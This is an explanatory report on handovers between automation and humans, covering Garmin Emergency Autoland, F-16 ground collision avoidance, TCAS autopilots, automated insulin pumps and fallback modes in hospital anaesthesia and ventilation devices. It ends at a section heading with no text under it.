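Garmin's Emergency Autoland flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it. The FAA first certified it in 2020, for aircraft that often have only one pilot. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a guarded button, and it can also start by itself. The timings below come from King Air Magazine (2023) and apply to the King Air. The sequence for erratic flying comes from AOPA's *Hands off*.

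| Sign of trouble | What happens first | When Autoland starts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches a Garmin control for 20 minutes | A message appears, then turns amber with a chime a minute later | After 30 more seconds without a response |
| The pilot keeps pushing the aircraft towards unsafe speeds or bank angles | The system nudges the controls back, then levels the aircraft | If the pilot leaves the levelling mode on for some time |
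| The cabin loses pressure above 20,000 feet | Emergency Descent Mode turns the aircraft left and descends to 15,000 feet | After one minute at 15,000 feet without any action by the crew |

The system then sets the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday call. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.

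Garmin Emergency Autoland looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within fuel range if that is shorter. It ranks airports by weather, wind, runway length and whether they have a control tower. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots and controllers, adds that the system is unlikely to pick an airport with more than 15 million passengers a year. Older versions of the software can pick a closed runway.

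When Garmin's Autoland activates, the cockpit screens switch to simplified flight information and instructions for passengers, such as to keep their hands and feet away from the controls. Passengers can talk to air traffic controllers through a touchscreen, which Garmin designed partly to keep them away from the autopilot disconnect button. A single press of that button cancels Autoland, so a pilot who recovers can take over at once, but a frightened passenger could also cancel it by mistake.

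Near the airport, the system broadcasts its intentions on the tower's frequency every 90 seconds. It lands using satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, brakes to a stop on the runway and, on many aircraft, shuts down the engines. It does not follow controllers' instructions or detect other aircraft, and it will not go around if something is blocking the runway. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on until the signal returns. Its safety therefore depends on controllers keeping other traffic clear of its path and the runway.

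### The Colorado activation

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* reports the account of the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically. An automated voice on the tower frequency at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft landed safely, and the pilots climbed out unaided.

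Both crew members had been conscious throughout. Buffalo River Aviation said they had chosen to leave Autoland on because they were in icy cloud over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that a nearby pilot recorded one of the crew saying they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel Autoland to use any other frequency.

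The controller and the crew were partly cut off from each other. Another pilot heard the crew on the emergency frequency reporting the loss of pressure, but the tower frequency carried only the automated message, and the tower controller described the aircraft as having no radio.

The system broadcasts that same message regardless of why it activated. The message gave the runway and the expected landing time, and it was correct that Autoland was flying the aircraft but wrong about the pilots. The Civil Aviation Authority advises controllers to assume a medical emergency on board, which is sensible because sending an unneeded ambulance does little harm. But controllers should not assume that nobody can hear them, because a conscious pilot may cancel Autoland at any moment and the aircraft may then leave the announced route. The Colorado controller allowed for the possibility that a pilot could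 hear by clearing the King Air to land on any runway "if you can hear me". A message such as "emergency autoland active, pilot condition unknown" would be true in every case.

The pilots were also supervising a system that Garmin had not designed to be supervised. According to The Air Current, the flight manual supplement did not mention that Autoland cannot go around. The Civil Aviation Authority had told British controllers this 14 months earlier. The omission did not matter in Colorado because the tower had closed the airport to other traffic. But if a vehicle had been on the runway, a crew that expected the system to go around could have taken over too late.

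### A system certified for the worst case

Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the company designed Autoland for a "post-catastrophic" situation, in which the chance of a good outcome is already low. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept lower reliability than they require of the automatic landing systems on airliners, which have two or three copies of key equipment. Garmin has not said which requirements the regulators relaxed.

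Whether Autoland reduces risk depends on the pilot's condition. Suppose, for illustration, that it crashed on one landing in a thousand. It would be far safer than the almost certain crash passengers face with an unconscious pilot, but much riskier than a landing by two healthy pilots on an ordinary day. The King Air's manual therefore limits Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation, which the FAA says can be partial.

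The Colorado crew's situation was between these cases. They were able to fly, but they were wearing oxygen masks in icing conditions and had an unexplained fault. US rules let a captain deviate from any rule to the extent an emergency requires. Their decision was reasonable given what they knew. Without the system's failure rate, no one can calculate whether it was safer than flying by hand.

The FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB was collecting information to decide whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Neither agency appears to have published findings. Garmin told AIN that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event.

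By October 2026, Garmin had counted more than 2,500 aircraft with Autoland. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported only one recorded real activation. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only half the time would have a 50 per cent chance of the same result. Most of the evidence that Autoland works still comes from Garmin's tests.

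There is even less on record about unneeded takeovers. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that Garmin called the Colorado activation the first use "from start-to-finish" in an actual emergency, so pilots may have cancelled earlier activations. Autoland notifies Garmin by satellite whenever it activates, so the company probably has the data to work out how often this happens.

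### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over for only a few seconds. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or lose track of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital terrain map. At the last moment when a recovery would still work, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

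The designers of the automatic collision avoidance system made preventing collisions their third priority, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, which is an unusual order (Skoog, 2009, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*). Pilots can switch the system off, and if they do so because it interferes with their flying, it cannot prevent collisions.

To find out how late the system had to act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain how the designers used the results to set a "nuisance budget":

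**nuisance budget = last moment for a successful recovery − earliest moment when a pilot would not find a recovery premature**

The designers measured this margin in seconds because height alone does not determine how soon an aircraft would hit the ground. An aircraft descending at 500 feet per second covers 750 feet in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 50 feet per second covers 75. An alarm set at a fixed height would come too late for the first aircraft or needlessly early for the second.

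Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the system depended most on whether it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked two arrowheads on the head-up display that move toward each other as a takeover approaches. The researchers warned that pilots could misuse this cue to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. Test pilots know the system unusually well, so squadron pilots may react differently.

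Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in service since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who passed out during a training flight. The system began the recovery, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull up harder.

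This count comes from the manufacturer, but it is fairly credible because the system acts only a second or two before a crash becomes unavoidable, when the pilot would have little time to recover alone. The count does not include unneeded recoveries or crashes that the system failed to prevent.

The same approach is harder to use on civil aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a version for light aircraft that works through an ordinary autopilot. The system caused few nuisance activations in 61 hours of test flying. But it cannot pull up as hard as an F-16 can, so it has to begin its recovery earlier, when an alert pilot is more likely to have the situation under control. In 2018, Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no near-term plans to use the technology on airliners.

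### Avoiding other aircraft

Airliners have a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby transponders and, if a collision is likely, instructs the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. Traditionally, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand.

On many newer Airbus airliners, the autopilot, rather than the pilot, can fly the avoidance manoeuvre instructed by the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). The autopilot's TCAS mode arms when the system first warns of nearby traffic and activates when it issues an instruction to climb or descend. Once the conflict is over, the autopilot heads back towards the selected altitude. The crew can disconnect it at any point. The mode exists because pilots may respond late, too strongly or in the wrong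 direction, and it activates without assessing whether the pilot is able to act.

In 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Russian crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while the cargo crew had followed their own TCAS advisory to descend. An autopilot coupled to TCAS would have made the Russian airliner climb unless the crew intervened, so the safer action would have been the default.

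Garmin's Autoland does not respond to TCAS instructions. If the aircraft keeps descending after a TCAS instruction to climb, the other aircraft's instruction may reverse, and that crew then has to change direction with less time left.

### When to take over and how to give control back

Autoland and the F-16 system both treat inaction as a sign that the pilot needs help, but inaction is much stronger evidence in the F-16. Almost any conscious pilot who knew the ground was two seconds away would already be pulling up, whereas a healthy pilot in a quiet cruise might easily touch nothing for 20 minutes. To compensate, Autoland prompts the pilot for a response before it takes over, and an alert pilot can respond with one button press.

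If a pilot collapsed ten minutes before landing, the King Air's 20-minute timer would not activate Autoland in time, so someone else would have to press the button unless another trigger came first. If anyone adapted Autoland for airliners, the delay would also limit its value as a backup for the proposed single-pilot cruise segments.

After a loss of pressure, it makes sense for Autoland to wait only briefly before taking over, because thin air can quickly disable a crew. But in Colorado the pilots did nothing because they agreed with what the system was doing. They could show that they were conscious only by cancelling it, and they still wanted its help. A button meaning "pilot conscious, continue" could correct the radio message and give the crew back their radios while Autoland kept flying.

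A system that is easy to cancel also needs to leave the aircraft in a state from which the pilot can safely take over. The F-16 system returns control after the aircraft has cleared the ground, so a pilot who is still confused has some time to recover. Autoland returns control whenever someone presses the button. A King Air pilot who cancels it just before touchdown takes over a slow aircraft with its wheels and flaps down, and may have only seconds to add power for a go-around.

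## Insulin pumps that hand control back to the patient

Unlike Autoland, which takes control from a pilot who may be unconscious, an automated insulin pump returns control to its user when it detects certain problems, even though the user may be asleep. The first commercial pump of this kind did so several times a week, and in one study a third of users had stopped using its automatic mode after a year.

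### How an automated insulin pump works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take glucose out of the blood. With too little insulin, glucose rises, which damages the body over years and can much sooner cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. With too much, glucose falls and the person may have a seizure or lose consciousness. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

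A pump delivers basal insulin, a slow background supply, and boluses, which are larger doses given for a meal or to bring down a high glucose reading. An automated system adjusts the insulin every few minutes, using readings from a sensor under the skin. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, counts six approved systems in clinical use. All six are "hybrid", which means the user still has to tell the pump about meals. Insulin takes time to absorb from under the skin, so a pump that waited for glucose to rise after a meal would always act too late.

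A young child's pump is supervised by a parent, who also needs to sleep. Trials require another person nearby as a backup, which ordinary users may not have. Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children 7–13 Years*, required an adult to be with each child at night. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System Pivotal*, required even adult participants to have a caregiver in the same building.

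### The MiniMed 670G

The FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G on 28 September 2016, at first for people aged 14 and over, according to *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*. Vigersky, Stone and colleagues reported for the manufacturer, in *Real-World Minimed™ 670G System Use and Glycemic Outcomes*, that more than 180,000 people in the United States had come to use it. Medtronic discontinued it in 2021.

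In Manual Mode, the 670G delivered basal insulin at preset rates. In Auto Mode, it adjusted the basal rate to the sensor readings. Auto Mode also included Safe Basal, an intermediate state in which the pump ignored the current reading and delivered a constant rate based on the user's past insulin needs. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* and *Exiting Auto Mode* list the conditions for leaving automatic control, and *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G* (Ozer, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) gives the limits for high glucose.

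| Condition | What the pump did |
|---|---|
| Delivery at the maximum automatic rate for 4 hours | Went into Safe Basal |
| Delivery at the minimum rate for 2½ hours | Went into Safe Basal |
| No sensor reading for more than 5 minutes | Went into Safe Basal |
| A fingerstick blood test at least 35% different from the sensor reading | Went into Safe Basal |
| Signs that the sensor was reading too low | Went into Safe Basal |
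| 90 minutes in Safe Basal with the problem unresolved | Went into Manual Mode |
| Glucose above 300 mg/dL for 1 hour, or above 250 for 3 hours | Went into Manual Mode |
| Blocked insulin flow | Went into Manual Mode |

Most of these rules make sense as checks on the sensor. If the pump has delivered as much insulin as it can for four hours and the glucose reading is still high, the sensor may be reading too high, and more insulin could be dangerous. If the pump has delivered almost none for two and a half hours, the sensor may be reading too low, and the patient may be going without insulin they need. A fingerstick test can show whether the sensor is wrong, but a person has to do it.

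The rule for prolonged high glucose has a different justification. The insulin may not be reaching the body, perhaps because the tube has come loose, and someone needs to check. But the rule also meant that the automation disengaged when the patient's glucose was furthest out of control.

Leaving Auto Mode could also remove a protection. In Manual Mode, the 670G could suspend insulin when glucose was low or about to be, but after an automatic exit the user had to turn this feature on in a settings screen. The Air France pilots similarly lost their stall protection when the autopilot disconnected, though in their case a failed sensor caused both.

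### One night with the 670G

Suppose an 11-year-old has pizza for dinner and the family underestimates the carbs in it. The glucose values in this example are invented, but the time limits are Medtronic's.

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Pump | What somebody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 230 | Reaches its maximum automatic rate | Nothing |
| 02:00 | 220 | Goes into Safe Basal and alerts the user | Do a fingerstick test and enter the result |
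| 03:30 | 220 | Goes into Manual Mode and sounds an alarm | Decide on a dose and turn on low-glucose suspension |
| 07:00 | 210 | Still delivers the preset rate | Restart Auto Mode |

A parent who wakes at 2 a.m. and enters a blood glucose result can restore automatic control in a few minutes. If nobody wakes, the child goes five hours without automatic insulin adjustment. This is not usually an emergency when the child's glucose is 210 or 220 mg/dL, and Manual Mode is no worse than an ordinary pump.

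The greater danger may come from responding only partly to the alarm. The parent might hear it at 03:30, give a correction dose and go back to bed without turning on low-glucose suspension. If the dose is too large, the pump will keep adding basal insulin as glucose falls, whereas Auto Mode would have reduced it. The parent will also have chosen the dose within minutes of waking, when sleep inertia is at its worst. The sensor can still sound a low-glucose alarm, but it will only help if the tired family wakes a second time.

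### How often control came back

In Forlenza's trial, 105 children used the 670G at home for three months. Auto Mode ended 5.8 times per child per week on average, mostly because of prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. Calibration meant entering a fingerstick result so the system could correct the sensor. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the 670G needed this two to four times a day.

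Exits from automated mode became less frequent with practice. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* (Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues, 2020) describes the training of 30 children in Qatar who had never used a pump. Exits fell from 8.4 a week in the first fortnight to 4.2 in the third month. Exits caused by missed calibrations fell from 3.3 to 1.3 a week, and those caused by high glucose fell from 2.8 to 1.2. The families were probably getting better at calibrating on time and at dosing for meals.

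Adults experienced with the 670G also had trouble staying in Auto Mode. Ozer and colleagues studied 37 who had agreed to use it at least 80 per cent of the time, but the participants managed about 68 per cent. Of the 1,194 exits, 30 per cent followed prolonged high glucose and 28 per cent followed the time limits on maximum or minimum delivery. Users switched Auto Mode off themselves in 14 per cent of cases. Even with the pump's data, the researchers could not identify the cause of 27 per cent of exits.

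### Giving up on automatic mode

*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports on a Stanford clinic's follow-up of its own patients. Of the 84 who received the 670G and agreed to take part, 79, aged 9 to 61, provided follow-up data. Nearly all of those with data from the first week had started Auto Mode successfully, but at least 22 of the 79 (28 per cent) were no longer using it at three months, 27 (34 per cent) at six months and 26 (33 per cent) at a year. The true shares may be higher because the percentages are based on all 79 patients, including those who missed visits.

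Most of the loss came in the first three months, when Petrovski's families also had the most exits. Of the 26 who stopped by the end of the year, 16 blamed problems with the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

Clinics elsewhere saw similar losses:

- In Colorado, 28 of 92 young people stopped using Auto Mode within six months, as Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports. Average time in Auto Mode fell from 66 per cent in the first month to 51 per cent in the sixth.
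- In Boston, 16 of 83 patients stopped within months, according to a 2019 announcement by the Endocrine Society. They mainly blamed the number of calibrations and the forced exits.
- In Australia, 71 children started on the system. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* found that time in Auto Mode fell from 78 per cent at four weeks to 63 per cent at six months, and ten children eventually stopped.

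Medtronic said in response to the Boston findings that it had since made many enhancements and that these would probably ease many of the problems, according to Drug Delivery Business' *Medtronic responds to usability concerns for its MiniMed 670G insulin pump*.

In Colorado, 21 of the 28 patients who gave up Auto Mode also stopped wearing the sensor. Those 21 patients lost the glucose alarms as well as the automation, so they had less protection than a pump and sensor without automatic dosing would provide.

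The children in Qatar did much better. None dropped out, and *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports that they were still using Auto Mode 86 per cent of the time after a year. Their structured training programme probably helped, but the clinic had also selected families who could manage the treatment and who had insurance or could pay, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from training.

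Alarms are a burden even when the automation stays on, and a system that relies on them to wake a caregiver or patient becomes less safe as that person learns to sleep through them. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review from December 2025, describes an anonymous survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted to not responding when a child's glucose alarm went off repeatedly. In another study, half of the former sensor users said they had stopped because of too many alarms. Some patients turn off the high-glucose alarm to get some peace.

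### Fewer exits with the 780G

Medtronic designed the 670G's successor, the MiniMed 780G, to leave automatic mode less often. The FDA approved it in April 2023, according to Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System*. It adjusts basal insulin and can also give small correction boluses every five minutes, so it can do more to lower high glucose before a person has to step in.

Carlson and colleagues tested this system on 157 adolescents and adults for about three months. The participants spent 94.9 per cent of the time in automatic mode, with 1.2 exits per person per week.

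| Study | System | Participants | Exits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrovski and colleagues, first two weeks | 670G | 30 children | 8.4 |
| Petrovski and colleagues, third month | 670G | The same 30 | 4.2 |
| Forlenza and colleagues | 670G | 105 children | 5.8 |
| Carlson and colleagues | 780G | 157 adolescents and adults | 1.2 |

Age accounts for some of the gap. In Carlson's trial, adolescents had 1.6 exits a week and adults 1.1. More than half of the participants had also used an automated pump before. Still, even the adolescents' rate is far below 5.8. High glucose was no longer among the three most common causes, which were the user switching the automation off (0.3 a week), a missed calibration (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2).

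About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, which the researchers defined as midnight to six. Those hours are a quarter of the day, so exits were about as frequent at night as in the daytime. At that rate, a user has an overnight exit roughly every three weeks. If the 670G's 5.8 exits a week had followed the same pattern, its users would have had more than one overnight exit a week.

The figures also give a rough idea of how long people stayed out of automatic mode:

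**time outside automatic mode = number of exits × average time until return**

Participants in Carlson's trial spent 5.1 per cent of the week outside Auto Mode, which is about 8.6 hours, or seven hours per exit. In Forlenza's, the typical child spent about 33 hours a week outside it, or a little under six hours per exit. The comparison is crude because some of this was time without a working sensor, but it suggests that the newer system did better because it exited Auto Mode less often, and that users were no quicker to restore it.

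A newer sensor removes another cause of exits, missed calibrations. Carlson's participants used the Guardian 3, which needed regular calibration. The Guardian 4 does not, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, a review of devices used in Europe in early 2023. Without missed calibrations, and with everything else the same, the 1.2 exits a week would fall to about 0.9.

The improvement seems to last. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* (2025) found that children's glucose control was as good after 24 months as after 12.

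### Limited automatic modes

The 780G can also stay in Safe Basal for up to four hours, instead of 90 minutes, before switching to Manual Mode. In the pizza example, this would move the switch from 03:30 to 06:00, when the family is closer to waking up.

After about 20 minutes without a sensor reading, Insulet's Omnipod 5 switches to a limited automatic mode. It stops responding to glucose and delivers the lower of the user's programmed basal rate and a rate based on recent insulin needs. Full automation resumes by itself when the readings return. Tandem's Control-IQ goes back to the user's programmed rate when it loses the sensor, and it also resumes by itself. If a child rolls over in bed and blocks the sensor's signal for half an hour, the family can sleep through it. Hospital devices can fall back differently because trained staff are nearby.

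Like other mode changes that the user did not command, automatic return can go unnoticed. Someone who sees that the automation has stopped may inject insulin with a syringe, and the pump does not count that dose. If the automation then resumes, it may deliver more. Automatic return is probably still worthwhile, because signal losses are common and injections during them are rare, but this risk makes a clear display of the current mode more important.

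A more accurate sensor justifies fewer exits from automated mode, but those exits can also act as a check when the sensor is wrong. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors could read falsely low for long periods. Some automated pumps use the 3 Plus. A pump receiving such readings would cut insulin for hours while appearing to work normally. The 670G's limit of two and a half hours at minimum delivery was annoying, but it would have prompted a fingerstick test in this situation.

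Some faults leave no automatic mode to fall back on. Tandem warned in August 2025 that a speaker fault in some t:slim X2 pumps could stop insulin delivery. The user then has to notice the alarm and switch to another source of insulin, such as injections.

### Mistaking what the pump is doing

The 670G displayed a shield when Auto Mode was on, and only the shield's white outline when the pump was in Safe Basal. A user who glanced at the screen could see a shield and assume that the pump was responding to glucose when it was delivering insulin at a constant rate. By default, the pump alerted users when it needed a fingerstick result, but they could turn this alert off. If they did, the difference between the two symbols was the main sign that the pump had switched to Safe Basal, much as three letters on a pilot's display can be the main sign of a mode change.

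Mistakenly believing that the automation is on matters most after an exit. A user may go to bed expecting the pump to cut insulin if glucose falls, though neither Auto Mode nor low-glucose suspension is active. The exit studies recorded when the automation stopped, but not which mode users thought they were in. On average, people took a long time to return to automatic mode. They may not have noticed the exit, but they could also have been asleep, waiting for a new sensor or fed up.

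Users can also expect too much from automation that is working. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that the term "artificial pancreas" can suggest a fully automatic system with nothing for the user to do. Even *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems* calls the 670G "fully automated", although the pump's users had to enter every meal. Someone who skips a mealtime bolus, expecting the pump to compensate, can end up with hours of high glucose and, on the 670G, an exit from automated mode.

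### False carbohydrate entries

Some patients who think the pump is giving them too little insulin enter carbohydrates they have not eaten. The 670G's design encouraged this because users in Auto Mode could not choose a bolus directly and could get one only by entering carbohydrates or a fingerstick result. A patient who disagreed with the pump's correction could leave Auto Mode or enter false carbohydrates.

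Suppose a patient's pump gives one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. The patient's glucose is 250, and the pump recommends one unit, but the patient wants four. The patient can get the other three by entering 30 grams of carbohydrate that they won't eat. This also bypasses a safety check, because pumps generally subtract insulin that is still active from a correction dose but not from a dose for food.

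If the patient was wrong, the pump can do little about it. It cannot take insulin back out of the body, only stop adding more:

**most insulin the pump can withhold = basal rate × time**

At a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour, the pump needs almost four hours to withhold three units, and glucose may fall too low well before that. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* also states that closed-loop systems cannot make up for a bolus based on an honest overestimate of carbohydrate.

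False entries can also affect later doses. The 670G recalculated its maximum automatic rate every day from the total insulin delivered, so insulin given for snacks the patient never ate could raise the limit. The patient's doctor also sees meals in the record that never took place and may adjust the wrong setting.

Many patients who report food they haven't eaten to get more insulin have managed their own doses for years, and they are sometimes right that the pump is too cautious, so they are not necessarily being careless. Diabetes educators tell patients not to lie to the pump, but this advice works better if patients have an honest way to get more insulin, such as a lower glucose target or a stronger setting for meals. The 780G offers a choice of targets, and its automatic corrections made up 22 per cent of all bolus insulin in Carlson's trial, so its users have less reason to invent food.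 Beta Bionics' iLet requires users only to announce that they are eating, not to count carbohydrates, but they can still announce a meal that does not exist.

### Whether the automation is worth the interruptions

Even the 670G improved glucose control. In Forlenza's trial, children's time in the target range rose from 56 to 65 per cent, or about two more hours a day, and they spent less time with low glucose. In Carlson's trial, time in range rose from 69 to 75 per cent overall and from 71 to 82 per cent at night. The largest gain came while the person supervising the pump was asleep, which is a strong argument for automation despite the alarms.

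Neither trial had a control group, and participants got more attention than ordinary patients do. Better evidence comes from FLAIR, a randomised trial in which 113 adolescents and young adults used both Medtronic systems for 12 weeks each. According to Carlson and colleagues' summary, time in range was 57 per cent at the start, 63 per cent with the 670G and 67 per cent with its successor. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the successor also produced fewer alerts.

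Rare harms are harder to judge. Carlson's participants had no episodes of severe low glucose in 14,134 days of full automatic use. By a standard statistical rule, that is compatible with one episode per user every 13 years. At that rate, a group as large as the 670G's users in the United States would have about 14,000 episodes a year. The trial also excluded people who had recently had severe low glucose or could not feel it coming on. These patients have the most to gain from automation and are in the most danger if it stops during the night and nobody wakes up.

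For most patients, the benefits of automation outweigh its drawbacks, and more clearly so with the newer systems. Patients benefited from the 670G's automation only while Auto Mode was on. In Colorado, average time in range rose by just six percentage points over six months as use of Auto Mode declined, and patients who spent more time in it had better long-term glucose levels. Good control may partly explain their greater use, since well-controlled glucose triggers fewer exits. Patients who stop using the pump get no benefit from its algorithm, so reducing unnecessary alarms and exits is part of making the treatment work.

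## Fallback and smooth transfer in anaesthesia, ventilation and surgical robots

An insulin pump that loses its sensor can usually deliver a steady background dose for hours without serious harm. Hospital devices have trained staff nearby, but their patients may be unconscious or unable to breathe unaided, and a wrong setting can harm them within minutes. The right fallback mode depends on which danger would harm the patient soonest.

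### Opposite fallbacks for the same drug

Propofol makes patients drowsy at low doses and unconscious at higher ones. It also weakens breathing and lowers blood pressure. Two automated propofol systems were designed to respond to trouble in opposite ways.

Sedasys, made by Johnson & Johnson, used propofol to lightly sedate patients for colonoscopies and similar examinations while they breathed for themselves. An overdose could stop their breathing, so Sedasys reduced or stopped the propofol when a patient's oxygen level or breathing rate fell too far. Only a clinician could raise the dose. The FDA approved it in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available, which limited how much money it could save. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016 because of poor sales, so the withdrawal is little evidence about whether the fallback was safe.

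AsisTIVA, made by the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, controls propofol, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant during surgery. It estimates the depth of anaesthesia from the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 calculated from the brain's electrical activity. Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023), in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, report that the system gradually raises the target concentration of propofol when the BIS signal becomes unreliable. The system also never lets the target fall below a set minimum.

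AsisTIVA's patients have a breathing tube, so they can survive some extra propofol. The greater danger is that a patient wakes up during the operation and cannot move or speak because of the muscle relaxant. However, the minimum propofol dose can be too high. One patient in the trial spent much of the operation more deeply anaesthetised than intended, with propofol already at that minimum.

### Hold, return to a preset, or stop

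A device that can no longer trust its measurements can hold its last setting, return to a preset one, or stop treatment.

| Treatment | Hold the last setting | Return to a preset | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol, patient breathing unaided | Dangerous if the dose is already too high | Safer if the preset is low | Usually safest, as the patient wakes up |
| Propofol, patient with a muscle relaxant | Usually safe for some minutes | Usually safe, but may not suit this patient | The patient may wake up unable to move |
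| Norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure | Usually safe briefly | May be far from what the patient needs | Blood pressure may collapse |
| Ventilator | Usually safe for some time | Safe if staff chose it for this patient | Fatal within minutes if the patient cannot breathe |

A device that sounds an alarm and waits for staff still needs a fallback, because it has to deliver either some treatment or none in the meantime. The fallback has to stay safe until staff have noticed the problem, understood it and acted, and their treatment has taken effect.

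Stopping norepinephrine fails this test. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure. A change in the infusion takes another three to five minutes to work, so the patient could have low blood pressure for more than five minutes. But holding the rate for long is also risky, because the patient may need less of the drug once bleeding stops or the anaesthetic wears off. For a drug that lowers blood pressure, such as the nitroprusside that the first automated systems delivered in the 1970s, stopping is often safer than continuing without a reliable reading.

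A ventilator can stop one kind of automatic control and continue another. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes control of the device, such as keeping the oxygen in the air supply at the level a doctor chose, from control of the oxygen level in the patient's blood. If the sensor falls off the patient's finger, the ventilator can stop adjusting the oxygen and keep delivering breaths. Briefly raising the oxygen as a precaution is reasonable for most adults, but too much can damage a premature baby's eyes.

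Holding a setting after a fault is safer when staff have set limits in advance. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II* describes a planned trial in which an automated ventilator could set the oxygen concentration only between 30 and 100 per cent, and the pressure at the end of each breath only between 5 and 12 centimetres of water. Any setting the ventilator held after a fault would therefore be within those limits.

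### Holding a setting is different from holding a reading

A device that holds its last setting stops reacting to the patient, while one that holds its last reading keeps calculating doses as if that reading were current. If the last blood pressure reading before a sensor failed was too low, for example, the controller would keep adding norepinephrine because the recorded pressure never rose, however high the real pressure went. Felippe and colleagues consider it acceptable to reuse the last reading for very short gaps but hazardous for long ones.

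The last setting can also be wrong, because the controller may have responded to a bad signal just before rejecting it. For example, an electric cutting instrument can make a patient's brain activity look higher than it is, causing the controller to raise the propofol dose. Holding that dose would preserve the error. A device can reduce this risk by using an average from before the signal deteriorated.

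In *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, the system held the estimated propofol concentration and alerted the nurse when signal quality fell below 50 per cent, then resumed automatic control when the signal recovered. Over a long period, holding a concentration is safer than holding a pump rate, because propofol builds up in the body and a constant rate can slowly deepen the sedation.

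Signal loss is too common to treat as a rare emergency. Van Heusden, West and colleagues (2014), in *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, drew on 45 operations, most of them under automatic propofol control. In a typical operation, electrical cutting interrupted the brain signal after 14 minutes, and the propofol syringe ran out after 27. They concluded that temporary hardware failure is likely in most operations. If clinicians had to take over full manual control at every alarm, the alarms would soon become a nuisance.

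### Withdrawing gradually

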